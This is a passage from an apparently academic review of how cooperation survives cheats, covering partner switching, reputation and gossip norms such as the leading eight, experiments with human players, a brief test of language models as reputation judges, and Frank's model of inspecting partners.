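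The limit also depends on how much cooperation is worth. If b is 10, the cheat must find each new victim in less than a ninth of a round on average, but if b is 1.5 he can take up to two rounds. Roving cheats should do best where lasting partnerships bring only a small net benefit.

Cooperating at first does not change the limit. A cheat who cooperates for several rounds before defecting earns the usual b − c in each of them. He still gains by defecting only if it brings in more than he would have earned by staying with his partner for that round and the s rounds he then spends searching for a new one.

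The earlier table covers the case where searching is free but many of the candidates are cheats. When half the population are defectors, a defector earns only 0.72 because he spends about three rounds with other defectors for every cooperator he meets.

Leimar and McNamara mention two remedies from the models: better detection of cheats, and costs of switching partners. New partners can create a switching cost by waiting before they help each other. Suppose every partnership begins with one round in which neither side gives anything, and partners are otherwise easy to find. A roving cheat then needs two rounds per victim and earns 1.5 per round. Cooperators whose partnerships last ten more rounds lose only one round in eleven and earn 1.82 per round. If their partnerships last only two more rounds, they earn 1.33, and the cheat again does better. Waiting therefore protects people who stay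 together for a long time but harms honest people who have to change partners often.

Penalizing movement itself is less reliable. *The impact of mobility costs on cooperation and welfare*, a 2024 paper modeling cooperators who clean up pollution around them, finds that defectors move much farther than cooperators and keep moving under a wider range of penalties. Only very high penalties keep both in place. A moderate penalty can therefore keep cooperators in place while defectors still travel to benefit from them.

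Cooperators and defectors also tend to coexist in other spatial models. In the simulations in *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki, 2013), cooperation survives through a continual chase in which defectors pursue groups of cooperators. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* (2017) finds that movement can sort cooperators into groups that merge and split, but that defectors persist alongside them.

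### Small settled groups and large anonymous ones

In a small group, a roving cheat runs out of victims. If a camp has 30 people, and each refuses to deal with him again after being cheated once, he can gain 3 from each of the other 29, for a total of 87, and then nothing more, even if nobody warns anyone else. A cooperator who earns 2 per round overtakes him in the 44th round. To keep cheating, he has to find another camp that will take him in.

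In a city of 100,000 strangers, a cheat who exploited one person a day would take more than 270 years to run out of victims. Victims can still leave him, but this does him little harm if he can easily find others who don't recognize him. By this calculation, roving cheats should do badly in small settled groups and better in large populations with many brief, anonymous dealings. Population size alone should not matter much, though, because people in a city who deal mainly with long-standing friends and colleagues give a cheat few openings.

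Ene and colleagues make a similar prediction about psychopathy. Mobile hunter-gatherers live in camps of about 30 to 40 people, depend on each other for food and childcare, and ostracise those who do not cooperate. Ene and colleagues therefore expect psychopathic traits to reduce reproductive success in these camps, and suggest that individualistic societies with more impersonal relationships may favour such traits. When their review appeared in 2022, nobody had assessed psychopathy in a small-scale society, so no comparison of the two kinds of society had tested the prediction.

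### Experiments in which people could change partners

Researchers have tested the simpler claim that people cooperate more when they can change partners. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, recruited 785 people online for 40 sessions. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, describe the design in detail. Groups had about 20 members, and the program linked a fifth of the possible pairs at random. In each round, a player either paid 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, or did nothing. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike, so they could not retaliate against one cheat without also hurting their other neighbours. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another.

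The groups differed in how often players could change their links. In some, the links never changed, and in others the program shuffled them at random every round. In the remaining groups, the program selected either 10 or 30 per cent of all pairs after each round. One member of each selected pair then learned what the other had just done and could make or break the link between them.

Cooperation declined in the fixed and shuffled networks, and in those where only 10 per cent of pairs came up for a decision. It stayed high in networks where 30 per cent of pairs did. Players mostly broke links with defectors and formed them with cooperators. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011), players who began by defecting were twice as likely to turn cooperative after others had shunned them.

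Leaving did not have to be quick. Even at the 30 per cent rate, a player had only a 15 per cent chance per round of being able to cut a particular neighbour, so a defector could expect to keep each link for more than six rounds, longer than the average game.

Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, had groups of 24 play 12 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which players could choose whom to drop and whom to approach. Both sides had to agree to a new link. Cooperation declined in fixed networks. When players could change links every round or every three rounds, it stayed between 80 and 100 per cent until the last rounds, then collapsed, as one would expect when everyone knows the game is about to finish.

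When players could change links every round, however, cooperators accepted about 40 per cent of defectors' proposals and rarely cut defectors off later. They lost only 1 point per round from a link with a defector but gained 4 from a new link with a cooperator, so they used their moves to find new partners. Wang and colleagues then raised the loss from a link with a defector to 5 points and made links between defectors unprofitable too. Deletions rose from 10 to 22 per cent of all changes, and in seven of nine games cooperation exceeded 90 per cent in nine of the 12 rounds. People apparently tolerate a cheat who does them only slight harm. The results come from only 108 people, many of whom played repeatedly.

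Experiments differ on how often people should be able to change partners. Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, tested 1,529 people in 90 networks and found that an intermediate rate was best. When links changed too fast, defectors attached themselves to cooperators faster than cooperators could get away, much as roving cheats do. Wang and colleagues saw no decline at high rates, even when players could change all 23 of their possible links every round, but links with defectors were expensive in that version of the experiment.

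Players in Wang's groups could also see everyone's recent moves, so part of the effect may come from reputation. Bownds (2018) reproduces the abstract of an experiment with 2,675 people that separated the effect of reputation from that of changing partners. Changing networks produced very high cooperation even when players knew nothing about a stranger's past, but fixed networks did equally well under some realistic conditions.

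*Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (2014) identifies one such condition, which is that the ratio of benefit to cost must exceed the number of neighbours. In the 2011 experiment the ratio was 2 and players began with about four neighbours, so its fixed networks did not meet this condition and were a weak comparison.

The option to change partners may not be enough to make selfish people cooperate, even though cooperating could help them attract and keep profitable partners. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, classified participants as egoistic or prosocial (inclined to care about other people's gains), then placed them in groups of one type or in half-and-half mixtures. Being able to change partners promoted cooperation among the prosocial players but, as the researchers had expected, not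 among the egoists. This suggests that leaving promotes cooperation more by keeping cooperators together than by reforming selfish people, although some early defectors in the 2011 experiment became cooperative after others shunned them.

The groups of 20 to 24 were also closed, so a defector soon ran out of new partners. They are reasonable models of a small, settled group, but poor tests of what happens in a large, anonymous one.

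## Reputation and gossip: how one victim's experience protects others

A victim who leaves a cheat protects only himself, because the cheat can move on to people who have never heard of him. But if those people learn what happened before he arrives, they can refuse to deal with him. In indirect reciprocity, people decide whether to help someone based on how that person has treated others, and they expect any return to come from third parties. Trivers mentioned the possibility in 1971, and the biologist Richard Alexander later named it and argued that it is the basis of moral systems.

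The process has four steps. Someone sees a man refuse to help a neighbour, judges whether the refusal was wrong, and tells other people. Later, one of them meets the man for the first time and uses what she heard to decide whether to help him. Theorists have worked mostly on the second step, judgment, because much depends on the rule people use to judge.

### How many people have to know

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models a population in which the same two players almost never meet twice. Each player has an image score that rises by one when he helps and falls by one when he refuses. Discriminators help only players whose score is high enough. In the simplest version, only the last act counts, so a player's image is either good or bad. A donor knows the recipient's image with probability q and otherwise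 assumes it is good.

In a population of discriminators, everyone who helps receives help in return. A defector with a bad image receives it only from donors who have not heard about him, a fraction 1 − q. The gap between the two is q, so cooperation can be stable only if

q > c/b.

Suppose again that b = 3 and c = 1, and that everyone has one turn as donor and one as recipient. Discriminators earn 2. A defector earns 1.5 if half the donors know about him, but 2.25 if only a quarter do. Defectors earn less than discriminators when more than a third of donors know about them. The threshold is the same in repeated meetings between two partners, where it applies to the chance of meeting again instead of the chance of being recognised by reputation.

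A defector starts with a clean record, so people must also interact often enough for a bad record to matter. If each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in a round, the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), where b is the recipient's gain, c is the donor's loss and q is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's record. When b is three times c, the average must exceed 2 rounds if donors know every record, 5 if they know half and 11 if they know 40 per cent.

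Discriminators must also be common enough. Someone who helps receives b later if the next possible donor is a discriminator who knows about the help. Over many rounds, helping is therefore worthwhile if bqx > c, where x is the share of discriminators. If q is one half, x must exceed two thirds. As with tit-for-tat, defectors win below this threshold and die out above it.

Group size matters because it affects q, the probability that a player knows another's reputation. In one set of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, about ten randomly chosen players saw each act, which is half of a group of 20 but a tenth of a group of 100. Cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population on average in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. Players had the same number of interactions in all three.

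The simulations never reached a stable state. Once discriminators had replaced defectors, unconditional cooperators sometimes spread by chance, as they can among tit-for-tat players, and defectors then returned. Cooperation was more stable when defectors tried to invade often, probably because long periods without invasions give unconditional cooperators time to accumulate.

The threshold for q does not hold in every model. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, where reputations and help are matters of degree, missing information mainly changes how fast opinions settle, without changing the overall conclusion. An observer who misses one act can still form an opinion from later ones.

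### Why refusing a cheat can look like cheating

Image scoring penalizes people who refuse to help a known cheat, because the score records only that they refused. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) describes the resulting dilemma, in which people either damage their own reputations by refusing to help cheats or undermine cooperation by helping them.

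A discriminator who refuses to help a cheat saves c = 1. On average, he will need help once before he next acts as donor, and if half the donors know about his refusal, he can expect to lose 1.5, so he would do better to help the cheat. In general, a discriminator loses more by refusing than he saves when bq > c, where b is the benefit of receiving help and q is the probability that a donor knows about his refusal. This is the same condition that makes a good reputation worth having.

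Mistakes have the same effect even without cheats. Suppose donors know everyone's last act, try to help only people with a good image, and fail by mistake in 5 per cent of their attempts. Each round, the share of players with a good image falls to 95 per cent of its previous level, because only players who meet a recipient with a good image try to help, and one in twenty of them fails. After 14 rounds less than half the population still has a good image, and eventually nobody does. *A tale of two defectors* (2003) proves more generally that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once players make errors.

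The economist Robert Sugden proposed the remedy, a rule called standing, in 1986. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone in good standing, so refusing a cheat doesn't harm one's reputation. With the same 5 per cent error rate, only about 5 per cent of people are in bad standing at any time, because a justified refusal no longer sets off further refusals. Cooperation based on standing is evolutionarily stable in the 2003 analysis. But standing requires more information than image scoring, since observers have to know why someone refused.

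In Roberts's alternative model, players choose whom in their group to help, if anyone, so they can pass over a cheat without having to refuse him. This produced almost maximal cooperation, whereas image scoring with random pairing produced cycles of cooperation and defection.

### The leading eight

In papers published in 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for all the reputation rules that sustain cooperation. An observer in their model considers whether the donor helped, whether the recipient was good or bad, and whether the donor was good or bad beforehand, which makes eight possible situations. A social norm labels the donor good or bad in each situation, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible norms. Combined with the 16 possible ways to decide whom to help, these give 4,096 pairs of norm and behaviour.

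Eight of the norms, now known as the leading eight, keep cooperation high and stable despite errors. They agree on how to judge five of the eight situations. Whatever the donor's record, helping a good person earns a good reputation and refusing to help one earns a bad reputation. A good donor who refuses to help a bad person stays good. The other three judgements can go either way, which gives 2³ = 8 norms.

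The table compares image scoring with four of the leading eight. Each entry is the donor's reputation afterwards.

| Norm | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Staying | good | bad | unchanged | unchanged |
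| Consistent standing | good | bad | bad if he was good, good if he was bad | good if he was good, bad if he was bad |

In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that stern judging, a norm under which anyone who helps a cheat gets a bad reputation, evolved in simulations where groups competed as well as individuals. In *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed a simple alternative called staying, under which observers don't judge how people treat those with bad reputations. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) worked out mathematically which norms are stable when everyone holds the same opinions, and these include the leading eight.

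### People seem to keep score

Experiments confirm that people help those who have helped others. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, reviews several, including one that he ran with Claus Wedekind. They put 80 Swiss students into groups of ten, under pseudonyms, and asked each in turn whether they would give up 2 francs so that another player would get 4. Players could see the recipient's full history as a donor, and the researchers told them that the same two people would not meet again with their roles reversed. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a higher average score for past giving than those who got none.

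A later experiment tested whether people use image scoring or standing. Each group had six participants and one player whom the researchers had secretly told never to give. If people used standing, they would not penalise donors for refusing to give to this player, but they did so nearly as often as image scoring predicts. The donors seem to have expected this, because they made up for the refusal by giving more to other people.

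Milinski suggests that people use the theoretically inferior rule, a running total of someone's acts, because it needs less information than standing does. To tell whether a refusal was justified, an observer has to know the recipient's standing, which depends on how he treated an earlier recipient, and on that recipient's standing in turn. An observer who missed one of these acts may be unable to judge. Missed acts matter less with a running total, because someone with a score of +15 is probably still cooperative. This is plausible, but the participants had watched every move and still did not use standing, so a lack of information during the game cannot be the reason. Milinski's explanation therefore requires that people acquired the habit when they had less information.

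### When people disagree about who is good

The leading eight strategies rest on the assumption that everyone agrees about who is good and who is bad. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption. In its model, each player keeps a separate record of who is good and who is bad, misses some of what happens, and occasionally mistakes help for a refusal or the reverse.

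One mistake can then spread. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that a man is bad and refuses to help him. She thinks her refusal is justified, but everyone who considers him good now considers her bad. If the population follows stern judging, anyone who helps him also looks bad to her and good to the rest. In the simulations, these disagreements multiplied until followers of stern judging were assigning reputations no better than random. Under another of the leading eight, called judging, everyone eventually regarded everyone else as bad.

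Another problem with four of the norms was that a bad person became good by refusing to help another bad person, so defectors could earn good reputations from each other. With equal numbers of defectors, unconditional cooperators and followers of the norm, the followers regarded between 31 and 50 per cent of defectors as good, depending on the norm. The more defectors there are, the more easily they can earn good reputations this way.

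The researchers then let each norm compete with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection in populations of 50, with b = 5, c = 1, a 5 per cent error rate and a 90 per cent chance of seeing each act. Consistent standing prevailed 89 per cent of the time. Judging prevailed 50 per cent of the time, but its followers never helped anyone. Two other norms, one of them staying, prevailed 24 and 30 per cent of the time, and four prevailed less than 1 per cent. Even consistent standing rarely produced average cooperation above 65 per cent, because populations recover slowly from a disagreement and new errors occur before they have recovered.

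Some of these norms may be more stable than these results suggest. Simple standing was among the four that almost never prevailed, yet *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) cites a mathematical result that simple standing can be stable under private judgement, whereas stern judging cannot. Both findings can hold because a norm may resist defectors once nearly everyone follows it, but be unable to return after defectors have taken over. Hilbe and colleagues also mention this possibility.

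The players in this model also never talk to each other. If they did, they could correct each other's mistakes, and Hilbe and colleagues expect that norms which fail under private judgement may then sustain full cooperation. *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), a news report, mentions early numerical evidence that communication reduced errors and raised cooperation.

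Another remedy is to judge reputations on a finer scale. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces the labels "good" and "bad" with a more graded opinion, so a single misperceived act shifts someone's reputation a little when it could otherwise have turned it from good to bad. Milinski's defence of running totals relies on the same property.

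### Reputation in groups

In the models so far, a donor faces one recipient and can refuse to help a cheat without hurting anyone else. In a common project, people can't withhold their contribution from a cheat without also hurting the other members. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such cases. In its main model, three randomly chosen players each decide whether to contribute 1 to a pool. The pool grows by a factor R, and all three share it equally, whether or not they contributed.

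If R = 2 and everyone contributes, each player gains 1. If one of them cheats and the other two still contribute, each player receives 4/3. The cheat keeps all of it, which is more than he would gain in a fully cooperative group, while each contributor nets only 1/3. Cheating therefore spreads if the others tolerate it, but the cheat gets nothing if they stop contributing.

The researchers checked all 262,144 combinations of norm and behaviour that the three-player model allows. With R = 2 and error rates of 2 per cent, 656 combinations were cooperative and evolutionarily stable. At R = 1.1, where cooperation brings only a small gain, 128 remained. All 128 follow a rule the researchers sum up as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player contributes when both others are good, and a good player may hold back without losing his reputation when exactly one of them is bad. Norms that follow this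 rule were also the most successful with four players.

Players stop cooperating when even one other member of the group is bad. A population that keeps cheats rare almost never has two in the same group, so how people respond to one cheat matters much more than how they respond to two. The rule is hard on the third member, who has done nothing wrong but also loses the benefit of the project.

With pairs, under any of the leading eight, the share of people with good reputations returns to the same level wherever it starts. With three players, the starting share matters under 12 of the 128 combinations. If enough people start with good reputations, most people keep good reputations and cooperate; otherwise, nearly everyone ends up with a bad reputation and nobody cooperates.

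The 12 combinations make it hard for people to redeem themselves. Under the strictest norms, bad players can recover only by contributing in groups where both other players are good. A quarter of groups meet this condition when half the population is good, but only one in a hundred does when a tenth is good. The less strict norms also let bad players recover by contributing when just one of the others is good, but these groups also become scarce as the share of good players falls.

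False accusations can trap a population in a state where nearly everyone is bad. In the case Wei and colleagues examined most closely, this happened only when observers wrongly judged people bad more than about 20 times as often as they wrongly judged them good. Undeserved good reputations help cheats hide, but they also give such a population a way to recover.

### Language models as judges

Wei and colleagues also tested how two large language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge players in the three-player game. They gave the models a description of the situation, the reputations of everyone involved and what one player did, then asked whether the act was acceptable. They repeated each case 50 times and replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters.

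Given only the basic facts, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing in nearly every case, much as an image scorer would. When they were also given either a summary of what the leading eight have in common or an explanation that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding, they became more willing to accept a refusal, especially if both other players were bad. They still accepted a refusal in only a minority of runs when exactly one of those players was bad, the case that determines whether cheats can spread.

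The paper concludes that the models are too forgiving to be reliable judges. This follows from the theory, because free riders could exploit a population that judged this way, but the researchers did not simulate one. The prompt's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its labels were neutral, but it described contributing as a choice to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden", which makes contributing sound admirable no matter who benefits. The models' first reaction also resembles that of the people in Milinski's experiment, who penalised others for refusing to give to a player who never gave anything.

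### Why people gossip

Few people see any given act, so reputation depends mostly on talk. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* cites estimates that two thirds of conversation is about social topics. Gossip can raise q quickly in a small group. If a cheat in a camp of 30 exploits one person, only the victim knows, which is about 3 per cent of the other 29. If the victim tells ten of the others, 38 per cent know, which is above the threshold of one third.

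If the cheat chose his victims at random in a city of 100,000, more than 33,000 people would have to hear the story for it to have the same effect. But the share that matters is the share of his likely next partners who have heard it, so the story may only need to spread through one trade or neighbourhood. Online ratings spread this kind of information among strangers, and *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* notes that buyers on the internet pay attention to sellers' reputations.

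Warning others takes time and may provoke the cheat, but a victim can still benefit from doing it if the listener later returns the favour. Suppose the speaker loses 0.1 by giving a warning that saves the listener from losing 1. The speaker's loss is one tenth of the listener's gain, so direct reciprocity can sustain the exchange of warnings whenever the two have more than a 10 per cent chance of dealing with each other again. People also have a stake in what happens to their relatives and regular partners. By this reasoning, gossip should be fairly honest among friends and less so among rivals, who may gain from each other's mistakes.

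In a trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Milinski reports that in experiments with this game, gossip about how receivers had behaved in other dealings strongly influenced whether senders trusted them, and that several pieces of gossip together conveyed a person's reputation fairly reliably. He also expects gossip about extortioners to spread, which would probably keep extortion rare even where a single victim would give in.

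Gossip can change even eyewitnesses' minds. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment in which all the participants had seen the same dealings, yet gossip altered their opinions and brought their later behaviour into line. A population needs this effect to resolve honest disagreements, but a convincing liar can also use it to override what people saw.

### False reports and polished images

A dishonest agent can attack a reputation system by slandering others. The obvious target is someone he has cheated or is about to cheat, because people will then discount what the victim says about him. The lie can also damage the reputations of those who believe it. If they refuse to help the victim, they will look bad to people who don't believe the lie, just as they would if they had made an honest mistake about the victim's reputation.

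In the three-player model, when errors are rare, the 128 best combinations lose about 2 per cent of the gains from cooperation for each percentage point of wrong "bad" judgements. Wrong "good" judgements hardly reduce those gains, but they make it slightly easier for defectors to invade. At a rate of 3 per cent, R has to exceed about 1.02 to keep them out. These figures are for random errors. A liar who chose his targets carefully could presumably do more harm.

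Listening to several people helps if they formed their opinions separately. If each report has a 20 per cent chance of being false, the majority of three reports is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 6 per cent. But if all five people heard the story from the same liar, the listener has in effect heard only one report.

The cheat can also protect his reputation by choosing when to cheat. Suppose word gets out about only 40 per cent of his dealings and he can tell in advance which ones. If he helps in those and cheats in the rest, he keeps a perfect reputation and earns 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 per pair of turns, against 2 for an honest player. Since a victim always knows what happened, the safest people to exploit are those who have nobody to tell or whom nobody will believe.

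Ordinary people also behave better when their reputation is at stake. In another experiment that Milinski describes, players in groups of six each contributed to a common pool under two pseudonyms. Only one of the pseudonyms also identified them in a second game, where they depended on others for help, and they contributed much more under that one. In a related experiment, contributions stayed high while rounds of the two games alternated, but collapsed once players learned there would be no more rounds of the helping game.

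With reputation kept as a running total, a player with a score of +15 can refuse to help 14 people in a row and still have a positive score. When Nowak and Sigmund let players take their own score into account, players using the most common strategy under full information stopped helping once their score reached 1. Under incomplete information, they continued until it reached 4, because many helpful acts went unnoticed. If, as Milinski argues, people treat reputation as a currency that is good for any kind of dealing, a cheat can also build a reputation where that takes little sacrifice, for instance through public donations, and exploit it where a victim has more to lose.

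A cheat can also escape his record by moving away or taking a new name. Milinski quotes the biologist David Haig: "For direct reciprocity you need a face, for indirect reciprocity you need a name." Distrusting every newcomer would stop him, but Nowak and Sigmund found that in their model, discriminators who trust strangers always outcompete those who don't. *A tale of two defectors* likewise concludes that indirect reciprocity should favour trust between strangers. A newcomer's potential victims can then judge him only by his face and manner.

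## Detecting dishonest agents, and the cost of staying alert

Retaliation, leaving and gossip all begin only after someone has been cheated. Until then, a cheat who acts like a cooperator passes for one, and the people he meets can judge him only by his face, talk and manner. The economist Robert Frank proposed in the late 1980s that these cues can be informative, because emotions reveal who is likely to keep a bargain. He also worked out that if checking a partner takes effort, cooperators stop checking when cheats become rare, and some cheats survive.

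### Emotions as commitments

Some opportunities are open only to people whom others trust to act against their own interest later. Suppose a shopkeeper is considering a second branch that she could not supervise. Hiring an honest manager would make them both better off, but a manager who cared only about money would steal, so she won't open the branch unless she can tell which kind she is hiring. A promise doesn't help, because a dishonest manager would make it too. A manager who would feel too guilty to steal can get the job if she can somehow tell that he would feel that way.

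Frank (1987) argues in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that people gain from being known to blush where trust matters, even though a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar. He extended the argument to other emotions in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, explains that guilt stops people from cheating when a cold calculation favours it, and anger makes them punish cheats even at a loss to themselves. Someone who expects an angry response is less likely to cheat.

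Emotions can also offset impatience. In the earlier tit-for-tat example, an impulsive person cheats because he counts a later loss of 2.7 as only 0.9, less than the 1 he saves immediately by cheating. If he would give up more than 0.1 to avoid feeling guilty, he cooperates and ends up better off. This works even if nobody notices his guilt, but among strangers who will never meet again, guilt that nobody can see is only a disadvantage.

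### When checking is worth the cost

Frank's model is a prisoner's dilemma with R = 4, S = 0, P = 2 and T = 6. Cooperators always cooperate, defectors always defect, and nobody can tell them apart without inspecting a partner, which lowers the inspector's payoff by k = 1. Inspection is always accurate. Cooperators who inspect deal only with each other and earn R − k = 3, which leaves defectors to deal with each other and earn 2. A cooperator who does not inspect earns 4x on average, where x is the share of cooperators. Inspection is therefore worthwhile only when 4x is less than 3, so cooperators must make up less than 75 per cent of the population.

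| Share of cooperators | Cooperators earn if they inspect | Cooperators earn if they take their chances | Defectors earn, given the cooperators' better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 3 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.4 | 2 |

When cooperators make up more than 75 per cent of the population, they stop inspecting, so defectors earn 2 more than cooperators and spread. When cooperators make up less than 75 per cent, they inspect, earn 1 more than defectors and spread. The population therefore settles at 25 per cent defectors. *Explaining Tastes*, a chapter of the instructor's manual to Frank's microeconomics textbook, solves the same problem with payoffs of R = 6, S = 0, P = 4 and T = 8 and an inspection cost of k = 1, and finds that a sixth of the population ends up as defectors.

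The general result is simple. A cooperator who does not inspect loses R − S each time she meets a defector instead of another cooperator. If defectors make up a share d of the population, inspection saves her d(R − S) on average, and it is worth paying for only if that exceeds k. The share of defectors therefore settles at

d = k/(R − S).

Defectors would settle at 2 per cent in Frank's example only if inspection reduced the payoff by 0.08, which is 2 per cent of what a cooperative dealing earns. If dealing with an honest partner were worth eight hours' work and dealing with a cheat were worth nothing, inspection would have to take less than ten minutes. In the donation game R − S equals b, so the share of defectors is k/b.

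If inspection costs nothing, the formula gives zero. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* illustrates this with defectors who are born with a D on their foreheads and can deal only with each other, so they die out. Programs that can read each other's code come close to this case. *Preferences and Cooperation* (Harris, 2018) describes the corresponding standard result in economics, that a preference for reciprocity evolves if people can observe each other's preferences at no cost.

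The formula does not include the temptation T. A larger T makes defectors spread faster while nobody is checking, but it does not change the point at which checking becomes worthwhile, which depends on the victim's loss. If every defector also inflicts a loss of 4 on his partner, a cooperator who meets one is 8 worse off instead of 4, and the share of defectors settles at 12.5 per cent. So when cooperators can inspect their partners, active harm makes defectors rarer. By the same reasoning, cheats should be rarest where a lot is at stake and checking takes little effort. The model therefore gives no single percentage for people who cheat in both small matters and large ones.

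Cooperators survive only if what they earn from each other (R), minus the cost of inspection (k), exceeds what defectors earn from each other (P). In Frank's example, they die out if k is more than 2. When k is just under 2, defectors settle at nearly 50 per cent, the largest share they can reach in this example without cooperators dying out. *Explaining Tastes* notes that in the textbook version, cooperators also die out if defectors earn 5.5 from each other, because cooperators who inspect earn only 5.

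If everyone kept inspecting, defectors would disappear. But when 80 per cent of people cooperate, inspecting lowers a cooperator's payoff by 1 and prevents an average loss of only 0.8, so each cooperator does better to stop, even though they would all gain later if they carried on. Once the population settles, cooperators' average payoff is 3 whether or not they inspect, compared with 4 in a world without defectors.

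Some of the model's assumptions favour cooperators. They find each other without delay even when they are rare, so unlike tit-for-tat players, they need no minimum share of the population to get started. They also know how common defectors are and change their behaviour as soon as it is worthwhile. If they learned more slowly, the share of defectors would swing above and below 25 per cent. The most doubtful assumption is that inspections are always accurate.

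### Whether people can predict defection

Frank tested this with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. They had 99 students talk in groups of three for half an hour, knowing they would play a prisoner's dilemma with each other afterwards. The students could promise to cooperate, but the promises weren't binding. They then predicted each other's choices more accurately than chance.

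Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and combined them with the original and two other replications, giving about 700 participants and nearly 1,400 predictions. They left out people who had announced that they would defect, since everyone believed them. The odds that a participant predicted cooperation were 2.2 times as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 3.6). The results varied widely, though. One of the three new experiments found no ability to predict cooperation, and another found an odds ratio of 4. Participants also predicted cooperation more often than it occurred.

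An odds ratio of 2.2 means detection is much less accurate than Frank's perfect inspection. If people trust 75 per cent of cooperators, at that ratio they also trust about 58 per cent of defectors. If a quarter of the population defects, choosing only partners who seem trustworthy raises the chance of getting a cooperator from 75 to about 80 per cent. With Frank's payoffs, this improvement is worth 0.18 per dealing, which doesn't justify giving up 1 to inspect a partner.

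It also would not keep defectors out on its own. In a donation game where help gives the recipient b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the helper, suppose cooperators help only those they trust. When almost everyone is a cooperator, each gives and receives help in 75 per cent of meetings and earns an average of 1.5 per meeting. A rare defector receives help in 58 per cent of meetings, gives none and earns 1.7. Cooperators would earn more than defectors only if b were more than about 4.4 times c.

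People may do no better than chance at detecting defectors when they do not know that a game is coming. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat for ten minutes in groups of three strangers of the same sex. Each then decided whether to keep 3 dollars or give them to another member of the group, who would receive double. The students then guessed what the others had done to them. They were right 109 times out of 206, compared with 108 expected by chance. In 87 per cent of cases, a student's guess matched their own choice towards that person, so many may have been justifying what they had just done.

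Outsiders who watched videos of the conversations did little better. Those who did not know about the game while watching came close to beating chance, but only because of viewers who were judging the opposite sex, a pattern the researchers had not predicted. Manson and colleagues also counted four gestures that an earlier experiment had linked to selfish play (crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the face and touching the hands), but the counts did not help predict who would defect.

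Sparks and colleagues suggest that their participants were more accurate because they had better conversations and knew that a game would follow. Manson and colleagues point out that talking about the game beforehand changes the task, because participants then have to recognise a lie about a particular choice. Recognising a dishonest person during an ordinary conversation is a different skill, and a cheat who has not yet made any promises gives his victims fewer clues.

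Other evidence is mixed. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, filmed students just before they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and recruited people around the world to guess the students' choices. Some raters saw videos, some saw photographs, and some saw no images. Raters predicted better than chance, both from first impressions and after learning how the players behaved in the first round.

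Myagkov and Orbell, in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, found that students choosing partners for a prisoner's dilemma favoured defectors over cooperators. The students sat in full view of each other but did not learn how anyone had played. In two sets of experiments, 7 and 8 per cent of the students who had never cooperated in the opening games went unchosen in a given round, compared with 23 and 21 per cent of the most cooperative ones. When the students bid for partners, they also tended to offer more for defectors. The researchers had expected choices to be random. But only 13 and 14 students were in the most cooperative group, so choices about a few individuals could have produced much of the difference.

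### Noticing a broken rule

Psychologists also use "cheater detection" for a narrower skill, which is noticing when someone takes a benefit without meeting the condition attached to it. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued from the late 1980s that natural selection has given people a specialised ability to do this. Their main evidence came from the Wason selection task, a reasoning puzzle in which participants are given four cards and a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Each card has one fact on the front and another on the back, and participants choose which cards to turn over to check whether any of them breaks the rule. The right answer is the card showing P and the card showing that Q is false.

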